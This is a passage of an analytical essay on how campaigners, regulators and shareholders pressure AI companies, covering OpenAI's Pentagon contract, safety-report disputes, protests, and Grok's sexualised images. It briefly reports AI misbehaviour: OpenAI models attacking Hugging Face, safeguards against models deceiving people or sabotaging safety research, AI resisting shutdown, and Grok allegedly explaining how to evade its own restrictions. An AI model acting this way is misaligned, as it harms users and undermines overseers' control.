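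OpenAI could afford the more realistic of these losses. Within 200 days of starting to sell advertisements in ChatGPT, it was earning ad revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*. The loss was also far smaller than the billions that Anthropic says it lost by refusing the Pentagon. But on the weekend of the deal, OpenAI's executives could not know how many people would cancel.

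### What changed in the contract

Altman and his colleagues first defended the deal. In a public question session on the Saturday night, Altman admitted that it "was definitely rushed", but said he had wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI industry. He also argued that elected governments, not technology executives, should decide how to use AI. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, said that a usage policy alone guarantees nothing, and that OpenAI would add technical safeguards. Asked about commercial data on Americans, she replied that OpenAI could not "protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets", according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*.

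On Monday 2 March OpenAI announced new clauses on that kind of data. The table compares the parts of the contract that appear in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

| Issue | Text published on 28 February | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | "All lawful purposes" | Unchanged |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information, as existing law defines this | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
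| Data bought from brokers | Not mentioned | The Pentagon "understands" that the ban covers deliberate surveillance with such data |
| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA | Could use the models, subject to existing law | May not use them without a new agreement, by the Pentagon's assurance |
| Autonomous weapons | AI may not direct them independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Unchanged |

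The clause on bought data was a real gain because the original text had not ruled out the practice that most worried Amodei. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI, called the new wording a significant improvement on surveillance but noted that it did nothing about autonomous weapons. The Pentagon can rewrite its own weapons policy, and Kahn reports that Bullock saw nothing in the published text to hold it to the current one. OpenAI disagrees, saying that the contract holds the Pentagon to today's laws and policies even if they later change, and that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because it supplies them only through the cloud.

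The new surveillance clauses still have weak points. They prohibit only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, which may not cover the bulk collection of Americans' messages that U.S. intelligence agencies have long carried out while officially targeting foreigners. The published text also does not define surveillance. OpenAI has not released the full contract, and unpublished clauses could weaken the published ones.

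This concession does not fit neatly into the five levels described earlier. It is a contract term, but it restricts the Pentagon rather than OpenAI. If the Pentagon broke it, OpenAI would have to act against its own customer, and outsiders would struggle to detect the breach.

### Why OpenAI reopened the deal

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Altman approached the Pentagon about changing the contract, so OpenAI was the first to respond to the pressure. Cancellations, staff anger, press criticism and the comparison with Anthropic all peaked on the same weekend, which makes their effects difficult to separate.

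The amendment's content suggests that OpenAI's staff and outside experts influenced it most. OpenAI did not meet QuitGPT's main demand, which was about political donations. Lawyers and other critics, by contrast, had spent the weekend asking about commercially bought data. Many OpenAI employees had already signed the open letter supporting Anthropic's limits. Leo Gao, the OpenAI researcher who later signed *Pacing the Frontier*, publicly called the contract's safeguards "window dressing". According to TechRadar, his colleague Noam Brown said that the original wording had left legitimate questions unanswered about legal surveillance with AI. In a message to employees that he later shared publicly, Altman explained the change and wrote that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

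The criticism was harder to ignore because Altman could see users leaving for a competitor while he was answering questions about the contract. Not all of them were following QuitGPT. One Reddit post urging people to cancel got 30,000 upvotes, while QuitGPT's Instagram account gained about 10,000 followers, according to Axios. The campaign gave some of the anger a name and a website, but the news would have caused a backlash without it. QuitGPT's protest outside OpenAI's headquarters took place on 3 March, the day after the amendment was announced, so it cannot have caused the change.

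Anthropic's refusal probably mattered more than the campaign did. It gave critics a specific standard to hold OpenAI to, and Altman had endorsed that standard earlier in the week. The Pentagon also had a reason to be flexible, since it was about to remove Claude and needed a replacement. One of its officials told Axios that the added language proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". The Pentagon could therefore accept the clauses without admitting it had conceded anything.

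### Why GPT-4o came back

OpenAI's users had forced a reversal before. When the company released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many people preferred GPT-4o's manner, and some had grown emotionally attached to the model. After they complained, OpenAI restored it within days for paying subscribers.

OpenAI could meet that demand on its own by restoring access to an existing model. The users who complained wanted to keep paying for its product, so giving in protected its income, and they could see immediately whether it had done so. Leaving the Pentagon contract would have meant breaking with a powerful customer that had just shown how it punishes a supplier. The donations were even harder for OpenAI to change, because the Brockmans had given the money personally. In March OpenAI acted as quickly as it had in August, but it kept the Pentagon deal and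 changed only the wording.

A product change can also be easy to reverse. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in 2026. Some of the company's other critics had reason to welcome this, since QuitGPT listed GPT-4o among the worst models for reinforcing users' delusions. Satisfying customers can conflict with making a product safer.

Both protests put pressure on OpenAI because customers could easily leave. The Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism* argues that cancelling ChatGPT takes about ten seconds and that the alternatives are as good or better. Anthropic had recently made switching easier with a feature that imports what another chatbot remembers about a user. A customer who switches hurts OpenAI more than one who stops using chatbots, because switching also strengthens a competitor.

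But a product that is easy to leave also creates problems for campaigners. Users can return as easily as they left, and a company gains little by making concessions to users who have settled elsewhere. The alternative also has to stay better on the issue that made them leave. QuitGPT suggested Google's Gemini as well as Claude, and two months later Google signed its own classified deal with the Pentagon.

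## Campaigns to hold companies to their safety promises

Some campaigners ask a company only to do what it has already promised. In 2023 and 2024 the leading AI developers told governments that they would test their models for serious dangers and report publicly on what they found. Groups such as PauseAI and the Midas Project have since looked for broken promises, and companies have sometimes published more information after these groups complained. Protesters who want the same companies to stop developing frontier AI have not won comparable concessions.

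### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, promised the Biden administration that they would test their AI systems before release, partly with independent experts, and publicly report the systems' capabilities and limitations (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

Sixteen companies made more detailed promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. If a company could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the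 model. Under paragraph VIII, companies would also explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders were involved in assessing risks.

The text gives companies a lot of discretion. It sets a deadline for the framework but none for reporting on a particular model, and it does not define deployment. Under its terms, companies should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" and may change their approach if they publicly explain why. Most of the later disputes were about these gaps.

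### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Within days it offered the model to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said that the release was "experimental", that Google had already run safety tests, and that it would publish a model card (a document describing a model and its testing) when the model was ready for full launch. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, called the omission an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits.

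Google then published the information in stages:

- on 16 April, a short model card with a brief section on safety;
- on 28 April, 17 pages of test results, which mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them;
- in late June, a longer report.

Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, told Fortune that the late, thin model card suggested Google had released the model before it finished testing, or possibly that it had finished but now withheld results until a model reached all its users. Unfinished testing would break the promise to test before release, while withholding results would only delay the report. Outsiders could not tell which had happened, which is the best argument for publishing the results on the day of release.

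PauseAI wants AI development halted, but here it chose a much narrower complaint. It held what it called its biggest protest yet outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promises, as PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* describes. On 29 August its British branch published an open letter to Demis Hassabis from 63 parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. PauseAI's volunteers had emailed their own MPs to ask for signatures. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) made three demands:

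- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it;
- publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models;
- say which government agencies and other outsiders test each model, and when.

Other companies had also fallen short. TIME noted that xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, and that OpenAI had released its Deep Research tool 22 days before publishing the tool's safety report. According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, OpenAI also declined to publish a report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model". Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind was nearby. British politicians also have more influence over a company based in London than over xAI.

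Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had checked Gemini 2.5. It also told TIME that Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had tested the model, and that AISI had received it only after the release. Google had not answered an earlier press question about whether it had shared the model with governments. Its answers therefore met part of the letter's third demand, for one model. They were also worse for Google than the letter's accusation, which was mainly about secrecy.

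PauseAI's background document accuses Google of violating the "spirit" of its promise to assess risks before deployment, and of "explicitly" violating paragraph VIII of the Seoul text by not saying whether governments were involved. I think only the second accusation is right. Google says it tested the model before release, and the Seoul text does not require a report by any date or entitle AISI to early access. But paragraph VIII requires only an explanation, and Google took five months to give one. Calling the model "experimental" is a poor excuse, since hundreds of millions of people can use it.

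### What Google did with later models

Google published safety results when it released Gemini 3 in November 2025. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, the launch announcement introduced by Pichai, said that AISI had received early access and that Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode had made independent assessments. The following month Google DeepMind (2025) announced a wider partnership with AISI.

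The reporting still had gaps. In its sections on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) summarises the findings of "third party evaluator(s)" without naming them. These evaluators had tested an earlier version of the model, which Google considered similar enough to the final one. A comment in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter welcomed the prompt publication but called it disappointing that outsiders knew so little about the external testing. Naming testers is clearly feasible, since the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists nine organisations that tested one developer's models. It also records that the longest continuous access before release was between two and three weeks.

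The letter may have contributed to these improvements, since they came less than three months after it. But journalists had been pressing Google since April, and Nolan and Kahn reported that the company had shared earlier Gemini models with AISI, so it was partly returning to an old practice. New rules for general-purpose AI had also begun to apply in the European Union in August, and California had passed SB 53 in September. The disclosure to TIME is the only result I would credit to the letter with much confidence.

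Google released its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon, only to a limited group on 30 September 2026, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described the model's safety work 13 days later. This gap would not have broken the parliamentarians' proposed rule, because they counted a model as deployed when the public could use it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on independent testing and on work with other third parties.

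Google has changed its practices but has not made the general commitments that the letter requested. On its safety framework page, Google DeepMind says it involves outsiders "where required or appropriate" and gives no timetable for reports, so Google could publish reports late again without breaking any promise on that page.

### The Midas Project and SB 53

The Midas Project, a nonprofit led by Tyler Johnston, has tracked which companies published the frameworks they promised in Seoul and how companies later edited their safety policies. This monitoring costs little and makes it harder for a company to weaken a promise unnoticed. Until 2026, however, the group could only embarrass companies that broke their promises.

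SB 53, the California law that also protects some whistleblowers, changed this. It requires AI companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million to publish a safety framework, according to Fortune (2026). They must also follow it and not mislead the public about whether they do. The state can now enforce a company's own written policy, which is the second of the five levels of concession.

The Midas Project made the first prominent accusation under this rule in February 2026, after OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Altman had said it was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI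 had released the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI answered that a model needed these safeguards only if it combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The company believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It said the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

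This defence has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests, while the Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Second, if the wording was unclear, OpenAI could have amended the framework before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. Still, OpenAI may have intended its reading when it wrote the framework, and a court might accept it.

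Only the state can settle whether OpenAI broke the law. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A violation could cost OpenAI millions of dollars, which is little for a company of its size. An official finding that it had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt it more.

Johnston called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of companies, which can write and change their plans as they like, as long as they follow them and are honest about them. OpenAI lobbied against the law in 2025 but called for it to go further in August 2026, a month after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. One expert told Fortune that stricter rules might also obstruct OpenAI's competitors.

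### Anthropic rewrites its policy

A company can also escape a promise by replacing it. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026, the same week it refused the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic published a third version, which no longer commits it to pause regardless of what competitors do. The new policy separates the measures Anthropic will take on its own from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic also promised a public list of safety goals and regular risk reports, one of which METR later reviewed.

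Anthropic gave three main reasons: tests for dangerous capabilities had produced less clear results than it had hoped, the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation, and one company could not realistically provide some of the strongest safeguards on its own. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued that stopping alone would help nobody if competitors carried on.

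I find this reasoning honest, but it undermines the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic and 15 other companies said they would not develop a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. That promise did not depend on competitors making the same choice. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they explain why, which Anthropic did, and SB 53 also allows changes. Campaigners can therefore hold a company to its policy only until the company writes a weaker one, and competition gives every developer a reason to weaken its policy.

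### Scoring the promises

The most systematic check on the White House commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They scored 16 companies against a detailed guide based on the eight commitments, using only what each company had publicly disclosed. In the published version, the companies averaged 54%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%. In an earlier version, the average was 52% overall and 17% for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft.

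These scores measure disclosure, which is not quite the same as keeping a promise. A company may guard its weights well but say little about how, partly because the details would help an attacker. The Midas Project accused the top scorer of breaking a rule despite all it had disclosed. The scores are more useful as a lower limit on what the public can verify. After two years, outsiders could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised.

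### Hunger strikes and office protests

Other protesters want much more than disclosure. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and delivered a letter asking Amodei to stop developing frontier AI. His protest inspired Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, to begin his own outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi asked only that Hassabis publicly state that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other leading companies did. Anthropic and Google continued to develop new models.

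In 2026 the protests grew and spread. On 11 July hundreds of people marched from OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, carrying banners such as "Stop the AI race" (Hunter, 2026, *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*). In August, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, demonstrators in pink "AI agent" vests entered the lobby of OpenAI's office in Bellevue, near Seattle, and sang "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI". Bishop (2026) says this protest drew national attention (*Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue*).

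On 20 October about two dozen people rallied at OpenAI's San Francisco office to demand a freeze on AI development. They were part of a walkout in 50 cities organised by Irreplaceable, a group that climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders had launched in August. Although they rallied at a company's office, the protesters wanted Congress to regulate AI, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026).

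Elliot Callender began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in late November 2026. He listed eight conditions and promised to stop if any one of them came true, as TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) explains:

1. Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products.
2. Anthropic halts all AI research, development and training, and spends at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a bilateral AI treaty.
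3. Governments ratify a treaty that halts further AI research, development and training.
4. California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.
5. Callender decides that his time would be better spent on something else.
6. Someone produces a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions.
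7. Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours.
8. His health falls below limits he has set.

Anthropic could meet only the first two conditions by itself, and the second would end its business. Such a long list gives a company little reason to negotiate, because the strike may end for reasons unrelated to what the company does. The request for a warning was more practical. Callender wanted the warning to explain why AI systems with very different goals might all seek resources or resist being shut down, and to tell users about the Hugging Face attack. He was still there on the third day, 27 November, and planned to make the same demand of OpenAI if Anthropic agreed.

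### Narrow and sweeping demands

The table compares the main demands by whether the company could have met them without anyone else's help.

| Demand | Could the company grant it alone? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google names its outside testers for each model | Yes, at little cost | Named three for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the same three for Gemini 3, but not every tester |
| Google publishes a timetable for safety reports | Yes, though it might delay a launch | No general timetable on its framework page; results came with Gemini 3 |
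| OpenAI follows its own safety framework | Yes, though it might delay a launch | OpenAI denied any breach |
| Anthropic stops developing frontier AI | Yes, by giving up its main business | Anthropic continued |
| Congress regulates AI and freezes its development | No | Not a decision for OpenAI |
| Anthropic puts an extinction warning on its products | Yes, but it might frighten customers | Not granted by the strike's third day |

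Narrow demands were more successful, though the gains were small. The company had already accepted the principle behind the demand, so it could not call the demand unreasonable and had to argue that it was complying. But a company that gives in may appear to admit that it broke its promise. Google and OpenAI both insisted that they had kept their promises, and Google improved its reporting without admitting wrongdoing.

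The protests with sweeping demands should be judged by more than what companies granted, because many of the marchers were trying to win over the public and legislators. PauseAI also used its narrow complaint about Gemini to build relationships with politicians it hopes will support a pause. The marches may also make a request for a safety report look moderate by comparison, which is known as the radical flank effect. However, none of these protests gave a company enough reason to stop development.

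Callender's warning shows that a demand can cost a company little to carry out and still be hard to win. Anthropic had already told investors in its share prospectus that AI could end humanity. Companies have a legal reason to disclose serious risks to investors, but nothing comparable obliges Anthropic to give its customers the same warning.

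## Grok's sexualised images: complaints to regulators and app stores

In the last days of December 2025, people began using xAI's chatbot Grok to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised images. Grok posted many of them publicly on X, Musk's social network. By mid-January, two countries had blocked Grok, regulators in Britain and California had opened investigations, and xAI had restricted the tool twice. Apple and Google kept the Grok and X apps in their stores. Two US states sued in November 2026, but Ofcom, the British communications regulator, and the European Commission had not yet decided whether X had broken the law.

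### An early warning

In August 2025, after xAI introduced a "spicy" mode for sexual content, the Consumer Federation of America and other groups, including the Midas Project, asked state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer law, to investigate. They warned that a flood of fake sexual images of real people could follow. Their complaint had no visible effect. In December xAI gave image generation and editing to all users, according to the Virginia lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) notes that internal documents suggest Grok's safety team had consisted of two or three people for most of the year.

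Because Grok posted its images in public, outsiders could count them. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week after Christmas. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that Grok had posted about 3 million sexualised images within days, including 23,000 of children. Vergnolle calls all 23,000 child sexual abuse material, but some may not meet the legal definition.

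### Three weeks in January

- On 5 January Ofcom asked X to explain how users had shared these images on such a scale. X's first public response, which Cress and McMahon (2026), in *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X*, quote, put the responsibility on people who prompted Grok to make illegal content.
- On about 9 January xAI limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers. Around the same time three US senators urged Apple and Google to remove X and Grok until Musk dealt with the problem, according to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*.
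- On 10 and 11 January Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. They lifted the blocks within about a month, after X promised safeguards.
- On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation.
- On 14 January 28 advocacy groups published letters to Apple and Google, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation. Late that day xAI announced limits on image editing for all users, according to Reuters' *California AG sends cease and desist letter to xAI on deepfake images* (2026).
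- On 16 January Bonta demanded that xAI stop making such images or helping others to make them. He gave it five days to confirm what it was doing, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026).
- On 23 January 35 state attorneys general asked xAI how it would stop Grok from making the images, remove existing ones and suspend the users responsible, as Digital Policy Alert's *35 State Attorneys General sent letter to xAI regarding nonconsensual intimate images* describes.
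- On 26 January the European Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its service, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

xAI introduced the limit to paying subscribers before either country blocked Grok, although Rankin presents it as a response to the national blocks and investigations. Press coverage, Ofcom's questions and public disgust are likelier causes. The limit was also a poor remedy, and campaigners wrote that it "does nothing but monetise" the abuse, according to DIGIT.

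The limits of 14 January went further and stopped Grok's public account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reported that the limits did not seem to cover the Grok assistant inside X. On the morning of 15 January, people in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still make images of real people in swimwear.

The law was probably a major reason for this second restriction. xAI applied part of it by location, and Musk said Grok's principle was to obey the laws of each country or state. A company worried only about its reputation would have had less reason to distinguish between countries. Bonta's demand and the letter from 35 attorneys general came after the restriction, so they cannot have caused it.

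### Apple and Google

Apple and Google were secondary targets. UltraViolet, an American women's rights group, organised the letters to their chief executives. In the letter to Apple's Tim Cook, UltraViolet (2026) and the other signatories argued that Grok's images were criminal and broke Apple's rules for apps. They asked Apple to remove both Grok and X because people could use Grok through either.

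This demand was well chosen in some respects, because Apple and Google can remove an app without waiting for a court and both had written rules they could enforce. But neither company had replied when DIGIT reported on the letters, and X and Grok were still available four months later. Apple or Google may have pressed xAI in private, but a private warning would have done little to reassure the public.

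Removing X would also have cut off a social network that many people use for news and politics, and provoked a fight with its owner. The standalone Grok app would have been easier to remove, but its users could then have moved to X. App stores are a strong secondary target only if their owners are willing to use their power.

UltraViolet's sister organisation and a bipartisan coalition of 55 groups then asked state attorneys general on 19 May to take legal action against Apple and Google, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that joined them. They accused the companies of profiting from dozens of apps that produce fake sexual images, with Grok as the most notorious example.

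### What a complaint can set in motion

A complaint requires little more than the time to write it and collect the evidence. If a regulator takes it up, the company may have to hand over documents that campaigners could not obtain. Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information within a week of opening its case. In its February update, Ofcom (2026) warned that companies can expect fines if they fail to answer accurately, completely and on time. Ofcom also used its own accounts to test X and Grok in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert.

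Compulsory investigation can uncover problems that nobody complained about. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, and that X fixed this immediately when Ofcom raised it. The fault had little to do with Grok, but a regulator with access to evidence found it and reported the fix, so the fix is closer to being verified than anything xAI announced in January.

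Complaints to regulators are limited by the laws those regulators enforce. Britain's Online Safety Act covers images that people share on X. It generally does not cover images that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the internet. If such an image is pornographic, the act applies but requires only an age check. Ofcom, the regulator, therefore could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images.

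Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases ask a court to block a site. But it can start that court process only while a breach continues, its head of online safety told a parliamentary committee (Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*). A company can therefore avoid a block by fixing the problem, or by shutting out British users, before Ofcom gets to court. Griffiths asked Parliament to consider letting Ofcom act earlier.

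### The cases in December 2026

Ofcom's case remains open. On 14 October it narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content and related complaints, saying this would help it finish sooner. It has not issued a provisional finding. Britain's privacy regulator opened a separate investigation of X and xAI in February.

The European Commission had also not announced a decision by 3 December, when Vergnolle called the case a test of whether the EU can enforce its Digital Services Act. The act requires X to identify and reduce serious risks from its service. X had filed three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok as part of its own service or as a related system. She also says the Commission needs political will as well as a good legal case, because of intense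 pressure from the US administration to enforce the act less.

In California, Bonta was still seeking confirmation in February that the conduct had stopped. He said xAI had deflected responsibility and still let paying subscribers make some sexualised content, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. No lawsuit or settlement had been reported by late November.

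Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies under consumer protection law on 23 November, alleging that the companies claimed to have safeguards that did not work. The company's assurances in January became part of the case against it, much as the SB 53 allegation against OpenAI rests on OpenAI's safety framework. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, a court order against further violations and the return of any illegal profits.

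By then xAI had renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence. The company said that it had tightened its protections promptly when "bad actors" misused the tool, and that it reports offenders to the police. The states allege that Grok can still make nonconsensual sexual images and gives users instructions for getting around its restrictions. No court has yet tested those claims. The attorneys general who wrote in January accepted that xAI's measures appeared to have reduced the volume of these images, but asked for proof that the measures were effective and would last (D.C. Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit Images*). So far, outsiders have only partly confirmed that the company has changed its conduct.

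### Chatbots and children

State attorneys general had already challenged AI companies in 2025 over how chatbots talked to children. On 14 August Reuters revealed that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta deleted the passages after Reuters asked about them. Eleven days later 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies, warning that they would hold the companies responsible for harming children. On 29 August Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or romance with teenagers, and would limit which AI characters they could use.

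Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, made a larger change that October, when it announced that people under 18 could no longer have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Megan Garcia had sued the company a year earlier over her 14-year-old son's suicide, and other families had since sued too. The FTC had also ordered Character.AI, Meta, xAI and four other companies to provide information about their chatbots' effects on children, and senators had just proposed banning AI companions for minors. In its announcement, the company mentioned press reports and questions from regulators.

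Reuters clearly caused Meta's first change. The attorneys general may have sped up the second, although a Senate inquiry into Meta had also begun. For Character.AI, the lawsuits probably mattered most, because they threatened the company with damages and kept the deaths in the news for a year. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with several families in January 2026.

Lawsuits take longer than letters but can be more binding. Meta's 2025 promises about teenagers and chatbots were only company policy. In August 2026, Bonta and 50 other attorneys general announced a proposed $17 billion settlement with Meta over Instagram and Facebook, nearly three years after the first of them sued. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the judgment would require Meta to make major changes within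 months, but a court must first approve it.

### Slower complaints against OpenAI

In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group, asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI and halt new commercial releases of its GPT models. That July the press reported that the FTC had sent OpenAI a long demand for documents about its data security and false statements its models had made about people. The complaint may have helped to start that investigation, but the FTC took no public enforcement action over the next two years, and OpenAI kept releasing models.

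Italy's privacy regulator got a quicker result in 2023 by acting on its own initiative. After a data leak, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. The regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, which OpenAI called disproportionate.

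Individual complaints moved much more slowly. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong birth date for a public figure and that OpenAI had said it could not correct the error. The case passed to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base, and was still pending almost a year later, when noyb filed a second complaint on behalf of a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. By then OpenAI had added web search to ChatGPT, and the chatbot had stopped repeating the story.

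### Why visible harm gets a response

The complaints against OpenAI also had identifiable victims, so having a victim is not enough. Grok's images were also public and numerous, and many were plainly illegal. Researchers could count them without access to xAI's systems. Bonta cited an analysis of 20,000 images, and Virginia and Oregon cited the estimate of 3 million and drew heavily on press investigations. xAI could also respond by restricting one feature, whereas OpenAI said it could not remove a particular falsehood from its model.

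Someone who complains that a future model could cause a catastrophe has none of these advantages. No one has been hurt yet, most of the evidence is inside the company, and training a dangerous model may break no law. The remedy may be to delay or abandon the company's main product. A regulator would look negligent if it ignored a photograph of an abused child, but it risks looking foolish if it acts early on a catastrophe that never happens.

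The August 2025 complaint about Grok failed when the harm was still a prediction, even though it concerned a familiar kind of abuse and a product already on sale. People worried about catastrophic risk have to make a less familiar case about systems that may not exist.

Laws that require companies to assess risks in advance could make such complaints more effective, because a regulator can punish a missing or careless assessment before anyone is hurt. The Digital Services Act already requires such assessments, but X left Grok out of its reports, and the Commission opened its investigation only after the images had spread.

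## Shareholder proposals and stock market listings

Shareholders can put pressure on a company by filing proposals about its conduct for all shareholders to vote on. Since 2024, investors have filed proposals about AI at the largest technology companies, and most have lost by wide margins. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had public shareholders until Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Anthropic's founders hold enough votes to defeat any ordinary shareholder proposal.

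### How a proposal reaches a vote

Before its annual meeting, a listed company sends shareholders proxy materials, which list the items up for a vote and let shareholders vote without attending. Morgan Lewis' *SEC Division of Corporation Finance Announces Major Changes to Rule 14a-8* (2025) explains that this Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule generally requires the company to include a shareholder's proposal unless the rule gives it a reason not to. Someone who has held $2,000 of shares for three years can qualify, so a small church pension fund can put a proposal before all of Alphabet's shareholders.

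Most shareholder proposals are requests, because state law puts the board in charge of running the company. Directors can ignore even a majority vote, but the same shareholders elect them. When a proposal gets 30% of the vote, directors learn that large funds disagree with them and might support a challenge to their seats. Such support helped a small fund called Engine No. 1 win seats on ExxonMobil's board in 2021. Sponsors can also withdraw a proposal in return for a promise from the company, so some of the most successful proposals never reach a vote.

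If a shareholder proposal gets less than 5% of the vote the first time, the company can usually leave it out of the next year's proxy statement.

### What investors asked for

Alphabet, Amazon and Meta shareholders voted on at least ten AI proposals in 2026, more than in any earlier year. Average support fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote. The table shows some of the main proposals since 2024.

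| Company and year | Lead sponsor | Request | Votes in favour | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2024 | AFL-CIO, a union federation | Report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | 37.5% | Opposed it, after SEC staff refused to let Apple leave it out |
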